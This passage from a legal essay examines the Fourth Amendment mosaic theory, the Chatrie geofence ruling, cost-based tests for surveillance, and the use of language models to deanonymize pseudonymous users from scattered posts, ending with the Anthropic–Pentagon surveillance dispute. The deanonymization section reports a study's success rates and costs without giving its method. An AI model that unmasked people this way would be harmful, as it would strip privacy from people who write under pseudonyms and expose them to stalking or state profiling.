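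The Baltimore and Illinois decisions can perhaps be reconciled, because the planes followed people and the pole cameras did not. But *Tuggle* is hard to defend if the concern is what a long record reveals. Eighteen months of footage of a front door can show who visits, who stays the night and when the household's routine changes, which is very close to what worried Ginsburg.

License-plate cameras fall between the two, because each camera stays in one place but a network can follow a car. Norfolk, Virginia, installed more than 170 of them. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two drivers argued that using the cameras was a search of everyone who drove there. Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead in February 2025 because he saw a resemblance to *Carpenter*. In January 2026 he ruled for the city, finding that the network could not track the whole of a person's movements. On that reasoning, the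 network could become a search if the city bought more cameras.

### How long, with which tools, and counted how?

Kerr had predicted this problem in his 2012 article. Courts traditionally ask whether each step of an investigation was a search on its own. Kerr argued that anyone who abandons this method needs a theory of which steps to add together, and that no such theory existed.

He began with duration. If officers set a tracker to switch on for one hour a day and leave it in place for 28 days, that could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. If the limit is seven days, it is unclear whether officers exceed it when they track someone for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days a few years later. A week of tracking also reveals far more about someone who drives all day than about someone who hardly uses a car.

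Courts also have to decide whether to count different surveillance methods together. Investigators had also watched Jones in person, obtained his phone's location records and put a camera outside his nightclub. A court could count each method separately or combine them, and could do the same with credit-card statements or lists of phone calls. Six days of GPS tracking, three of phone records and one of visual surveillance might count as ten days or only six. If state and federal agents each track a man for five days without consulting each other, a court has to decide whether to add the two periods together.

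Kerr did not object to the aim. He uses *equilibrium-adjustment* for the practice of tightening or loosening protection to restore the balance of power that a new technology has upset. But he wanted courts to do this by deciding whether a method is always a search or never one, as the Court did for wiretapping in *Katz*. He doubted judges could settle all these questions before the technology became obsolete.

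Defenders of the theory had offered little in reply. Kerr quotes one group of scholars as writing that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges". Several privacy scholars told the Supreme Court in *Jones* that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in Fourth Amendment law. Christopher Slobogin went further and drafted a statute with fixed limits, such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. Kerr pointed out that a legislature can choose such numbers, but a court is supposed to derive them from the Constitution.

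Alito had given a more practical answer in *Jones*: officers who are unsure whether they are about to track someone for too long can get a warrant. That would settle many of Kerr's puzzles, but it helps least at the start of an investigation, when officers often use unregulated methods to gather the evidence they need for a warrant. *Carpenter* also showed that the Court could pick a number when it had to. Kerr responded in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that if a week of records is a search, the police might ask for six days and 23 hours, and then ask again. He added that how much a new fact reveals always depends on what the police already know, so no fixed quantity can mark the point at which a mosaic appears.

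### *Chatrie*: 19 phones, then nine, then three

Kerr wrote that brief for *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. The case began on May 20, 2019, when a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage and witnesses indicated that he had approached from a neighboring church and seemed to be talking on a phone. The police learned nothing more, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to hand over data about phones in a certain area at a certain time.

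The warrant went to Google, which ran a service called Location History. More than 500 million people had turned it on, and it then recorded their phones' positions about every two minutes, whether or not they were using them. Google searched these records in three steps:

1. It gave the police anonymous data on every phone found within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
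2. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each user's movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

Okello Chatrie, one of the three, had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

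Six justices held that this was a search. Kagan wrote for Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but on property grounds. He reasoned that Chatrie's location records were his "effects" because he could review, edit, export and delete them. Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion in which he argued that the Court should not have taken up the question, so only Alito and Barrett maintained that there had been no search. The lower courts had been much more divided, with the full Fourth Circuit splitting seven to seven.

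Kagan compared Location History with the cell-site records in *Carpenter*. Location History took a reading every two minutes, or 720 a day, against 101 for Carpenter's phone. It could place a phone within about 20 meters and estimate which floor of a building it was on. It was also more personal, because users consulted it as a kind of diary, whereas few people know that cell-site records exist. But the police had taken only two hours of Chatrie's records, against seven days of Carpenter's, which made the comparison harder.

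### Why two hours were enough

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life, and wanted the police to be able to obtain some hours of location data without it counting as a search. Ginsburg had used the mosaic theory to explain why a long record is a search even though a short one is not, and the government now used it to defend collecting short records.

Kagan replied that there is no minimum quantity, since even a single trip to a psychiatrist can be private, as Sotomayor had written in *Jones*. More fundamentally, Kagan wrote, the Court had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far". The agents in *Katz* recorded just 18 minutes of conversation, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

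In footnote 9 she listed questions that a grace period would raise, much like Kerr's. She asked whether the limit would be two hours, six hours, a day or six days. If it were six hours, an officer might request one six-hour stretch of data, skip half an hour, and request another six. State and federal investigators working on the same case might each get their own allowance.

The government also conceded that tracking someone into a private home would probably be a search, even for two hours, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search does not depend on what officers find. As in *Kyllo*, officers cannot know beforehand what they will learn, so whether obtaining the data is a search must be settled from the start. This rule is sensible for officers, but it is hard to reconcile with *Karo*, where monitoring a beeper became a search once the beeper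 was inside a house. Alito cited *Karo* for a narrower remedy, in which a court can exclude any data that shows someone inside a private place and keep the rest.

Kagan's other argument is about the database, which let the police reconstruct anyone's movements after the fact, in any place they chose, with almost no effort. No earlier police force could have watched everyone everywhere in case a crime occurred. She called this "a virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can observe any inmate at any time. She wrote that when officers can pick the two hours they want from such a record, the short period is more a convenience for them than a limit on their power.

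These two arguments are consistent if the relevant quantity is how much the police could have demanded, not how much they took. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because it is odd to give so much weight to the size of Google's records if quantity does not matter. The same distinction answers Gorsuch's question about why an officer may tail a man for two hours without conducting a search. The officer has to pick him out beforehand and cannot learn where he went last month by tailing him now.

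Kerr thought the new power was smaller than it looked. In his brief, he quoted Richard Salgado, who had helped write Google's policy on these warrants and called them little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Most offenders had not turned on all the necessary settings. Kagan acknowledged some uncertainty about how often the technique worked, but noted that Google had received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A low success rate is some evidence that the tool did not help much in solving crimes, but weaker evidence that it had little effect on privacy, since the police obtain bystanders' movements whether or not they find the offender.

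### Alito's dissent

Alito and Kagan had both signed the opinion in *Jones* that separated short-term from long-term tracking, and Alito still thought the distinction was right. He wrote that the Court had called its *Carpenter* decision narrow and left periods under a week undecided, but that the majority now required a warrant for any phone-location data that police get from a company, however brief and innocuous. He was correct that this was a large extension. Kerr, who had also expected a narrower reading, called the opinion "surprising" in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

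Alito also argued that the circle was centered on a public place and that Chatrie had volunteered the data. A phone works without Location History, and about two-thirds of Google account holders had not turned it on. Kagan replied that the second batch of data had shown people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. She added that Google repeatedly pressed users to turn the service on, warning some that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not tell them how often it would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so accepting the government's argument would also have exposed their email and photographs.

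Kagan has the stronger argument on the facts of Google's prompts, but Alito made a good point about line-drawing. The majority avoided deciding how many hours are too many, but now has to decide which records are protected. Card payments can reveal a person's donations, doctors and bars about as well as location records can, and people can hardly avoid making them. The Court has nonetheless left its 1976 decision on bank records in place. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches, and the majority did not answer. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says it is unclear what happens to warrants that ask Google who typed in particular search terms.

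He also objected that the ruling would have little effect. Courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant, so Chatrie will probably stay convicted. Google had also moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025, and then said it could no longer answer such warrants. NC Criminal Law agrees about Chatrie's conviction but points out that many other companies, including Starbucks, still collect customers' locations.

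### Does the mosaic theory survive?

The mosaic theory has mostly failed as a method of counting observations to decide when a search has occurred. Under Ginsburg's version, or Alito's, officers could start with something that was not a search and end up conducting one by continuing. That is hard to reconcile with Kagan's view that surveillance is either a search or not from the beginning. Her rule is that obtaining phone-location data is always a search. Kerr had recommended this kind of all-or-nothing rule since 2012, although he would have said that obtaining Location History is never a search. Kagan's approach may also have made it easier for Kavanaugh to join her opinion, since he had shared Sentelle's concern about aggregation in 2010 and *Chatrie* did not require him to find that several observations, none of them a search, together became one.

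The insight behind the theory has fared better than the theory itself. Kagan still needed it to explain why a database of everyone's movements differs from a police tail. But the collection that matters has changed. Ginsburg looked at the 28 days of data that the police had gathered, while Kagan looked at all the data they could obtain.

Outside phone-location data, courts have not settled whether many permitted observations can add up to a search. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had stayed on public roads, and plate cameras also record on public roads. The rule against minimum quantities does little for a driver in Norfolk, because a single photograph of a license plate on a public street is almost certainly not a search. The driver has to argue that a great many photographs together are one. *Chatrie* strengthens that argument, since a plate database also lets the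 police look back at people they had no reason to suspect. *Chatrie* does less for someone like Tuggle, whom the cameras recorded only at home. But a judge who rules for the driver will probably have to decide how many cameras are too many, which is no easier than deciding how many hours of surveillance are too many.

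## Can a fall in cost alone create a new power?

Kagan objected to Google's database partly because the police could search it with almost no effort. Yet in *Knotts* the Court had declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional, and a cheap way of following a car may reveal no more than an expensive one. Several judges and scholars nonetheless think that a large enough fall in price gives the police a new power, because the expense had previously kept them from watching most people.

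### Expense as a form of protection

Justice Samuel Alito made this argument in his *Jones* concurrence. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". To follow a car constantly for four weeks, the police would have needed a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, which only an unusually important investigation would have justified. A GPS tracker made it easy and cheap. Alito thought an eighteenth-century constable could have done something similar only by hiding in the suspect's coach, which he considered implausible.

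*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) takes its title from this joke. It also quotes an earlier warning by Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Garcia* (2007). Posner ruled that the police had not conducted a search by putting a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, but he declined to extend that ruling to tracking everyone. The new technology allowed "wholesale surveillance", which had previously been too expensive. He thought it premature to approve such a program merely because it was an efficient alternative to hiring another ten million officers to tail every vehicle.

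Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, explained more generally how expense can limit conduct as a law would. He uses the term "structural constraint" for a physical or technological obstacle to conduct. People build some of these on purpose, such as a fence around a field. Others, which he calls *latent*, are by-products of the technology of the day. Nobody has needed a law against looking into a stranger's closed bag from across the street, because nobody could do it. The practical obscurity of scattered records is another example.

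The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld defined one kind of legal right by what other people have a duty not to do. Surden argues that an obstacle can have the same effect as such a duty, and he calls the resulting protection a *structural privacy right*. It is more fragile than a legal right because an inventor can remove it without any legislator deciding to. People may also not notice that they depended on it until it is gone.

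When technology removes an obstacle to some conduct, Surden wants lawmakers to ask whether society was relying on that obstacle in place of a law. If it was, he wants them to restrict only the conduct they object to. He does not think the law should replace every lost obstacle, because obstacles also block harmless and useful conduct. His question is a sensible one for a legislature, but it does little to help a judge decide whether the Constitution already protects what the obstacle used to protect.

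### Restoring the old balance

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argued that the Supreme Court already makes this kind of correction. He imagined a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools. Each later invention helps one side or the other. Cars made it easier for criminals to escape, so the Court lets the police search cars without a warrant. The theory predicts that the Court will often tighten protection when a tool makes evidence substantially easier for the government to get. Kerr compared judges to drivers in the mountains, who press the gas pedal uphill and ease off downhill to keep a steady speed.

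On this theory, a small saving in police time should change nothing, but a very large one might call for a new rule. Kerr also wanted the Court to wait until a technology and its uses had stabilized before ruling on it. Waiting makes particular sense for costs, because the prices a judge compares early on may be out of date a few years later.

Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that many decisions do not fit Kerr's theory. He argued that the Court should have allowed the thermal imager in *Kyllo* if it wanted to restore the colonial balance, because people then heated their homes with fires and anyone on the road could see the smoke. He thought the decisions that let the police follow beepers and record dialed phone numbers made the opposite error, allowing more than the colonial balance would. Kerr had compared what those decisions allowed with what investigators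 could learn in a small colonial community, but Slobogin thought the comparison held only if there were hundreds of investigators or they had superhuman abilities. He also complained that different judges could choose different baselines, and that Kerr had described the theory in a way that would fit either outcome in *Jones*, which the Court had not yet decided.

Slobogin took the theory to be a form of originalism, the view that judges should apply the Constitution as people understood it when it was adopted. Kerr (2012) replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that Slobogin had misread it, because its baseline is a time before the new tool arrived, which need not be 1791. The Court had by then decided *Jones*, and Kerr thought that all three main opinions supported him. Scalia had tried to preserve the level of privacy from 1791, Alito the level from the "pre-computer age", and Sotomayor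 the level from before the "digital age". Kerr conceded that the theory does not determine who should win a hard case. He wrote that it "frames the debate" and doubted that any theory of the Fourth Amendment could do much more.

This reply deals with the charge of originalism but strengthens the complaint about baselines. If a judge can choose any date before the new tool, the theory rules out very little. The law professor Matthew Tokson calls it "virtually unfalsifiable" in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book. When a new technology appears, a court can apply the old rule by analogy or adjust it, and either choice fits the theory. Tokson's best example is Kerr himself, who presents *Carpenter* as a prominent case of equilibrium-adjustment but thinks the Court decided it wrongly, because the location records were not precise enough to justify a new rule.

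### The price of following one person

Alito did not say how much cheaper GPS tracking was, or how much cheaper it had to be to make a legal difference. Bankston and Soltani tried to supply both figures. They estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow one person around the clock in a city and its suburbs for one day, a week and the 28 days in *Jones*.

Their estimates start with the cost of an FBI agent, which is about $131,000 a year in salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours, or $50 an hour. One agent on foot is easy to notice and easy to lose, so covert surveillance usually takes a team, placed around the target to follow him whichever way he goes. A team of five costs $250 an hour on foot and $275 in five cars, since each car adds about $5 an hour in running costs. A single car costs $105 an hour because it carries two people, one to drive and one to navigate.

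A beeper lets one car with two agents do the work of five cars. The agents also spend a total of four hours installing and removing it, which adds $200. A GPS tracker requires the same four hours of work and costs another $40 a month in fees, but nobody has to follow the car. For phone tracking, Bankston and Soltani used the prices phone companies charged police in 2009.

| Method | One day | Seven days | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
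|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $1,200 | $8,400 | $33,600 | $50.00 |
| Five agents on foot | $6,000 | $42,000 | $168,000 | $250.00 |
| One car | $2,520 | $17,640 | $70,560 | $105.00 |
| Five cars | $6,600 | $46,200 | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Beeper and one car | $2,720 | $17,840 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | $100 | $700 | $2,800 | $4.17 |
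| Phone tracking, AT&T | $125 | $275 | $800 | $1.19 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | $30 | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

The big savings come from methods that need no agents on the road. The GPS tracker also costs the same for four weeks as for one day, so officers using one, unlike those who tail a suspect in person, have no financial reason to stop when they are learning nothing.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb from these figures that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if the technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance would cost without it.

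Bankston and Soltani's rule matches the Supreme Court's rulings on tracking people in public. Over 28 days, following someone with five cars costs only 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so under the rule using a beeper on the road is not a search, as the Court held in *Knotts* and *Karo*. A beeper costs about 295 times as much as a GPS tracker, so the rule treats GPS tracking as a search, which fits the view of five justices in *Jones*. Phone tracking is also far cheaper than a beeper over a day or more, so the rule pointed to the result the Court reached in *Carpenter* four years later. The rule cannot explain why monitoring the beeper in *Karo* became a search once it was inside a house, since the price had not changed, but Bankston and Soltani accept that private places have separate protection.

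A court can check prices, which gives the rule one clear advantage over asking what people expect. But the earlier cases are only weak evidence for setting the threshold at ten. The beeper cut costs by a factor of 2.6 and the GPS tracker by a factor of 295, so a threshold of five or a hundred would have fitted them just as well. Bankston and Soltani admit that the number is somewhat arbitrary, and they offer cost as one consideration among others.

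### What the ratio depends on

The figures leave out the time that agents spend reading what a device has recorded. This omission hardly matters for a long investigation. If agents had spent 100 hours on the 2,000 pages of locations in *Jones*, the cost would have risen from $240 to $5,240, still less than a thirteenth of the cost of a beeper. But the omission can change the result for a single day of tracking. A beeper then costs about 11 times as much as a GPS tracker, and including one hour of reading the tracker's log would lower the ratio to about nine.

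Bankston and Soltani also leave out fixed costs such as equipment, on the grounds that the police spread them over many cases. That is reasonable for a car or a tracker in regular use, but less so for a network of license-plate cameras, where the city pays most of the cost before any officer looks up a driver. Leaving out the fixed costs makes each lookup seem almost free. If they were included, the same network might look expensive in its first year and break the tenfold rule only once officers used it often.

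The answer also depends on which older technique a court uses for comparison. By these figures, a beeper costs less than half as much as five cars but slightly more than one car. Simmons (2013), in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, also treats the beeper as a little more expensive than an ordinary tail. The choice of comparison matters even more for phone tracking. Over 28 days, Sprint's service costs an eighth as much as a GPS tracker, and T-Mobile's costs nearly 12 times as much. If courts compared phone tracking with GPS, none of the three companies' services would break the rule over that period. Bankston and Soltani avoid this by treating GPS and phone tracking as one generation of technology and comparing both with the previous generation, but the prices do not show where a generation begins or ends.

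Police could get around this rule by cutting costs in several smaller steps. Suppose they replace five cars, which together cost $275 an hour, with a device that costs $50 an hour, then with one that costs $9 and then with one that costs $1.50. No single step cuts the cost by a factor of ten, yet the last device costs less than a hundredth as much as the cars. A court could prevent this by always comparing new devices with a human team, but it would then need a reason for choosing that baseline, which is the problem Slobogin raised about Kerr's theory.

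The rule also reopens the question of how long tracking can last before it is too long. Most of the cost of a GPS tracker comes at the start, so at these prices it falls to a tenth of the cost of a beeper only after about 21 hours, and to a tenth of the cost of five cars after about nine. A shorter period of tracking would pass the test. In *Chatrie* the Court refused to allow such a grace period for phone-location records.

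More basically, a ratio does not show what the police could afford before. The FBI could have paid $184,800 to follow one important suspect for 28 days, so for that job a GPS tracker only made an existing capability cheaper. But the FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use when the Court decided *Jones*. Following 3,000 people with five-car teams for 28 days would have cost about $554 million, compared with $720,000 using trackers. Bankston and Soltani calculate that the teams would have needed 15,000 agents, 1,215 more than the FBI employed, even if every agent worked around the clock. With 50-hour weeks, they would have needed about 50,000.

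Before GPS, the FBI could track any one of those people but not all of them at once, so the fall in cost did give the FBI a result that was new to it. A small-town police department might not have been able to carry out even one month-long tail.

### Is cheap surveillance more intrusive?

Simmons thinks that judges such as Alito have the analysis backward. Surveillance has two kinds of cost in his account, the money and time that the police spend and the privacy that other people lose. If a new method saves money and takes no more privacy, it is simply an improvement. He puts the two kinds of cost into one equation:

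(C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>P</sub>) × X = E(S<sub>1</sub>) + P(S<sub>2</sub>)

C<sub>A</sub> is the administrative cost and C<sub>P</sub> the cost in privacy. The benefits are E, the chance that the surveillance helps convict the right person, and P, the chance that it prevents a crime, each multiplied by the seriousness of the crime. X is the productivity of the method, or how much crime control society gets for what it gives up. Simmons wants the law to encourage methods with a high X.

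Simmons then divides cheaper surveillance into two groups. Some of it is no more intrusive than what it replaces. An officer who suspects that a car is stolen can check its license plate on a dashboard computer in moments, and the driver loses no more privacy than if the officer had checked a paper list. Other methods may be more intrusive, such as GPS tracking, devices that record dialed numbers, and cameras in public places. For these, he would ask whether the money saved and the extra chance of solving a crime outweigh the extra loss of privacy. Alito does not count the savings as a benefit and treats the low price only as a sign that the surveillance is intrusive.

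The equation does not settle hard cases, because nobody knows how many dollars a given loss of privacy is worth. Simmons admits this, and he does not say that the Court reached the wrong result in *Jones*. His division is still useful, because it separates two things that Alito treated as one. A dashboard computer may well cut the cost of checking a license plate by more than a factor of ten, but it would be odd to require a warrant for that reason.

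It is often hard to tell which group a method belongs to, because the answer can change with the amount of use. In Simmons's example, one camera in a park shows the police no more than an officer on patrol would see. But if a city puts cameras in every park, street and public lobby and sends the pictures to one control room, it has the equivalent of thousands of officers watching everybody. Simmons concedes that the more cameras there are, the harder it is to believe that they cause no additional loss of privacy.

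Simmons also considers the argument that expense itself keeps police from overusing surveillance. Officers will not follow someone day and night for a month unless they already have good evidence of a serious crime, but they may use a cheap tracker on a hunch, or for no reason at all. Simmons answers that the link between price and intrusion is too crude for courts to rely on. He would have judges assess how intrusively the police actually use a method, without assuming that a low price will lead to overuse.

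That is fair up to a point, but another part of his argument works against it. He points out that the police tend to favor cheap and intrusive methods because other people bear the loss of privacy. If so, cost was one of the few things that made officers choose their targets carefully, and a court has good reason to worry when that limit disappears. By the time judges can measure how intrusive a method has become in practice, the police may have used it on many people.

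### Cost as one factor among three

Tokson (2020), in *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy*, gives cost a smaller role. He argues that the justices' intuitions about privacy depend on three things: how intimate the place or information is, how much information the police seek, and how much the investigation costs. The police are more likely to have conducted a search when the first two are high and the cost is low. Tokson writes this as:

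xI + yA − zC > threshold

I, A and C stand for intimacy, amount and cost, and x, y and z for the weight of each. He does not claim that anyone could calculate the result. In practice, he says, the Court usually rules the way at least two of the three factors point. If two of them conflict and the third is neutral, intimacy counts most, then cost, then amount.

Tokson gives several reasons why low cost matters even if each person loses no more privacy than before. The police can watch more people, most of them innocent. Elected officials may also ask what a large expense is for. He cites evidence from England, where operators of cheap video surveillance often looked for minor offenses such as loitering. Many of the resulting interventions removed homeless people or groups of teenagers from shopping areas although nobody had committed a crime.

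To test the model, Tokson and three law students read the 41 cases since 1967 in which the Supreme Court had applied the *Katz* test. These cases contained 50 rulings. The readers rated the intimacy, amount and cost of each investigation on a seven-point scale and averaged their scores. The model made predictions for 49 of the rulings, and 46 were correct.

This match is impressive, but it probably overstates how well the model would predict new cases. The four readers scored the cases from the Court's opinions, so they could see how each case was decided and how the justices described the surveillance. Tokson told the students not to defer to those descriptions and did not explain the model to them beforehand, but these precautions only partly solve the problem. When he used the students' scores alone, the model matched 43 of the 50 rulings.

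The cases show that cost alone does not determine whether something is a search. Shining a flashlight into a car and asking a phone company to record dialed numbers are both cheap, but the Court held that neither was a search. It did find a search when investigators went through an office and a burned house, which takes a lot of time and effort. In Tokson's model, low cost usually points to a search only if one of the other two factors does too. That is often the case, because police who can collect information cheaply tend to collect more of it.

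## Does AI analysis of scattered personal data cross the line?

A GPS tracker gives the police information they did not have before, while a language model can give its user new knowledge about people from public posts or records that an agency already holds. Judges asked to regulate this use and evaluators who want to measure it must both decide whether the model adds a new ability or only speeds up reading that people could already do.

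### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people write online under invented names and, over the years, mention their city, job or old university. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) can identify such people. One of the six authors works at Anthropic, the AI company whose later dispute with the Pentagon centered on a similar claim.

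In their first experiment, the researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, to name the person.

The agent got 226 of the 338 right, a *recall* of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases, so its *precision*, the share of names it gave that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish the agent, its exact instructions or its settings.

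Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who really had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran the agent on 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They could not be sure, because this time they had no confirmed identities to check against.

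A second group of experiments asked models to match two profiles of the same person from a large pool. At 90% precision, the LLM methods found up to 68% of the matches, while the best method without an LLM found almost none. One test used only what people had written about films in different Reddit communities. From a pool of nearly 10,000 people, the model matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The mosaic theory describes this kind of effect, in which remarks that each reveal very little about a person can together identify them.

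### Why the result is both cheaper and new

Lermen and colleagues write that the models use clues "a skilled investigator would recognize", and that the change is in the cost. By their account, AI has made an existing capability cheaper.

They estimate that the AI agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. At $50 an hour, the figure Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, three hours of an investigator's work would cost $150, or between 38 and 150 times as much as the model. That is far above the tenfold threshold Bankston and Soltani proposed, though the comparison assumes that the investigator would succeed about as often as the AI agent.

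The argument that the capability is new depends on comparing the LLM with other software. Earlier automated methods needed tidy data, such as lists of film ratings. Lermen and colleagues adapted the best-known one, which two researchers had built to identify Netflix customers, and used it to match LinkedIn pages with Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the adapted method found 0.1% of the matches, against 45.1% for the LLM method. So none of the older software they tried worked on ordinary writing at scale. Another older approach, perhaps one based on writing style, might have done better than 0.1%.

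Whether the capability is new or just cheaper depends on who is using the model. Hacker News had about 89,000 active users in the researchers' data. Trying to identify all of them with the model would cost between $89,000 and $356,000, at $1 to $4 each. Investigators spending three hours on each user would need 267,000 hours, which is more than 130 people working full-time for a year and about $13 million in wages. An intelligence agency could have paid that if it had cared enough about the forum, so for the agency the capability is cheaper. But it might not have found enough people to do the same for every large website. A stalker who could never have afforded an investigator and lacks the skill to do the work can now get a result for a few dollars, so for the stalker the capability is new.

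### How far the test results carry over

Lermen and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms. The 338 Hacker News users had linked to their real identities on their profiles, so most of them were presumably not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. In the Reddit tests, the researchers made each pair of profiles by splitting one account in two, and the halves are probably more alike than someone's public account and a secret one.

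Most of the matching tests were also easier because every person had a match somewhere in the pool. Pool size mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers matched LinkedIn pages with Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. They extrapolate that recall would be about 45% with a million.

They argue that even if recall is lower for ordinary users, the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same. That may be true, but it would not keep precision at 90%. Suppose the agent worked on 338 people who were more careful, again named the wrong person 25 times, and got only 34 right. Its precision would be about 58%, and an agency that acted on those answers would investigate 25 strangers along with 34 targets. The agent might avoid this by declining to answer more often, but it would then find even fewer people.

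The results are therefore strong evidence about people who scatter a lot of detail under one name, but much weaker evidence about careful people.

### What agencies already buy

Government agencies can start from purchased data instead of public posts. Data brokers collect location records, browsing histories and other details from apps, websites and public records, and sell them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two civil-liberties groups, described the government's purchases in a court brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

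The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and check where else any of them has been. Other military customers got location data from a company whose code was in a weather app, dating apps and a popular Muslim prayer app. Several parts of the military also bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

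Locate X serves much the same purpose as the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*. But *Chatrie* concerned records that police demanded from Google, so it does not directly settle whether an agency conducts a search when it buys similar records. According to the ACLU and CDT, no federal statute forbids such purchases, even of data the government would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, and intelligence agencies read the constitutional limits narrowly.

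Agencies were buying and searching location data years before they had a frontier model. Putting names to anonymous location trails is not new either. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that four points in space and time could single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records.

The ACLU and CDT nonetheless maintain that AI makes surveillance far more comprehensive and intrusive, not just "a degree more efficient". But most of their examples are about speed. They write that software can process in moments what would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months, and can connect names with devices faster than any person. Their better argument is that AI can combine different kinds of data. A tool like Locate X handles coordinates, but a language model can analyze coordinates together with browsing records and years of social-media posts, and describe where someone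 works and worships and what they say online. A good analyst could write such a profile of one person, but no agency has enough analysts to profile everybody.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This was roughly the worry that led to the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

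On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes him as saying that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. His example was the government's purchases of movement and browsing records. He also wrote that if such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. His argument resembles Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment, but Amodei wanted to restore the balance through a contract rather than wait for a court.

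The government held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other vendors and none would ever have a veto over it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios it was completely reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law, although he thought the lack of clear rules had fed the distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the department's existing policies were sufficient and the dispute was more about personalities and politics.

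Purchased data seems to have been the main obstacle in the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon. People briefed on the talks have said that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial data about Americans. In an internal memo reported by The Decoder, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The memo gives only one side's account, but it fits the other accounts. Anthropic appears to have been more worried about data the government could get without a judge's approval than about data collected under a surveillance statute.

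OpenAI signed a deal within hours of the talks failing. It accepted "any lawful use" and said the agreement made clear that domestic surveillance was unlawful. Fortune (2026) reported that many people doubted this offered much protection, since the government has often treated buying and analyzing bulk data on Americans as legal. If that practice is legal, a ban on unlawful surveillance would not cover the case Amodei described.

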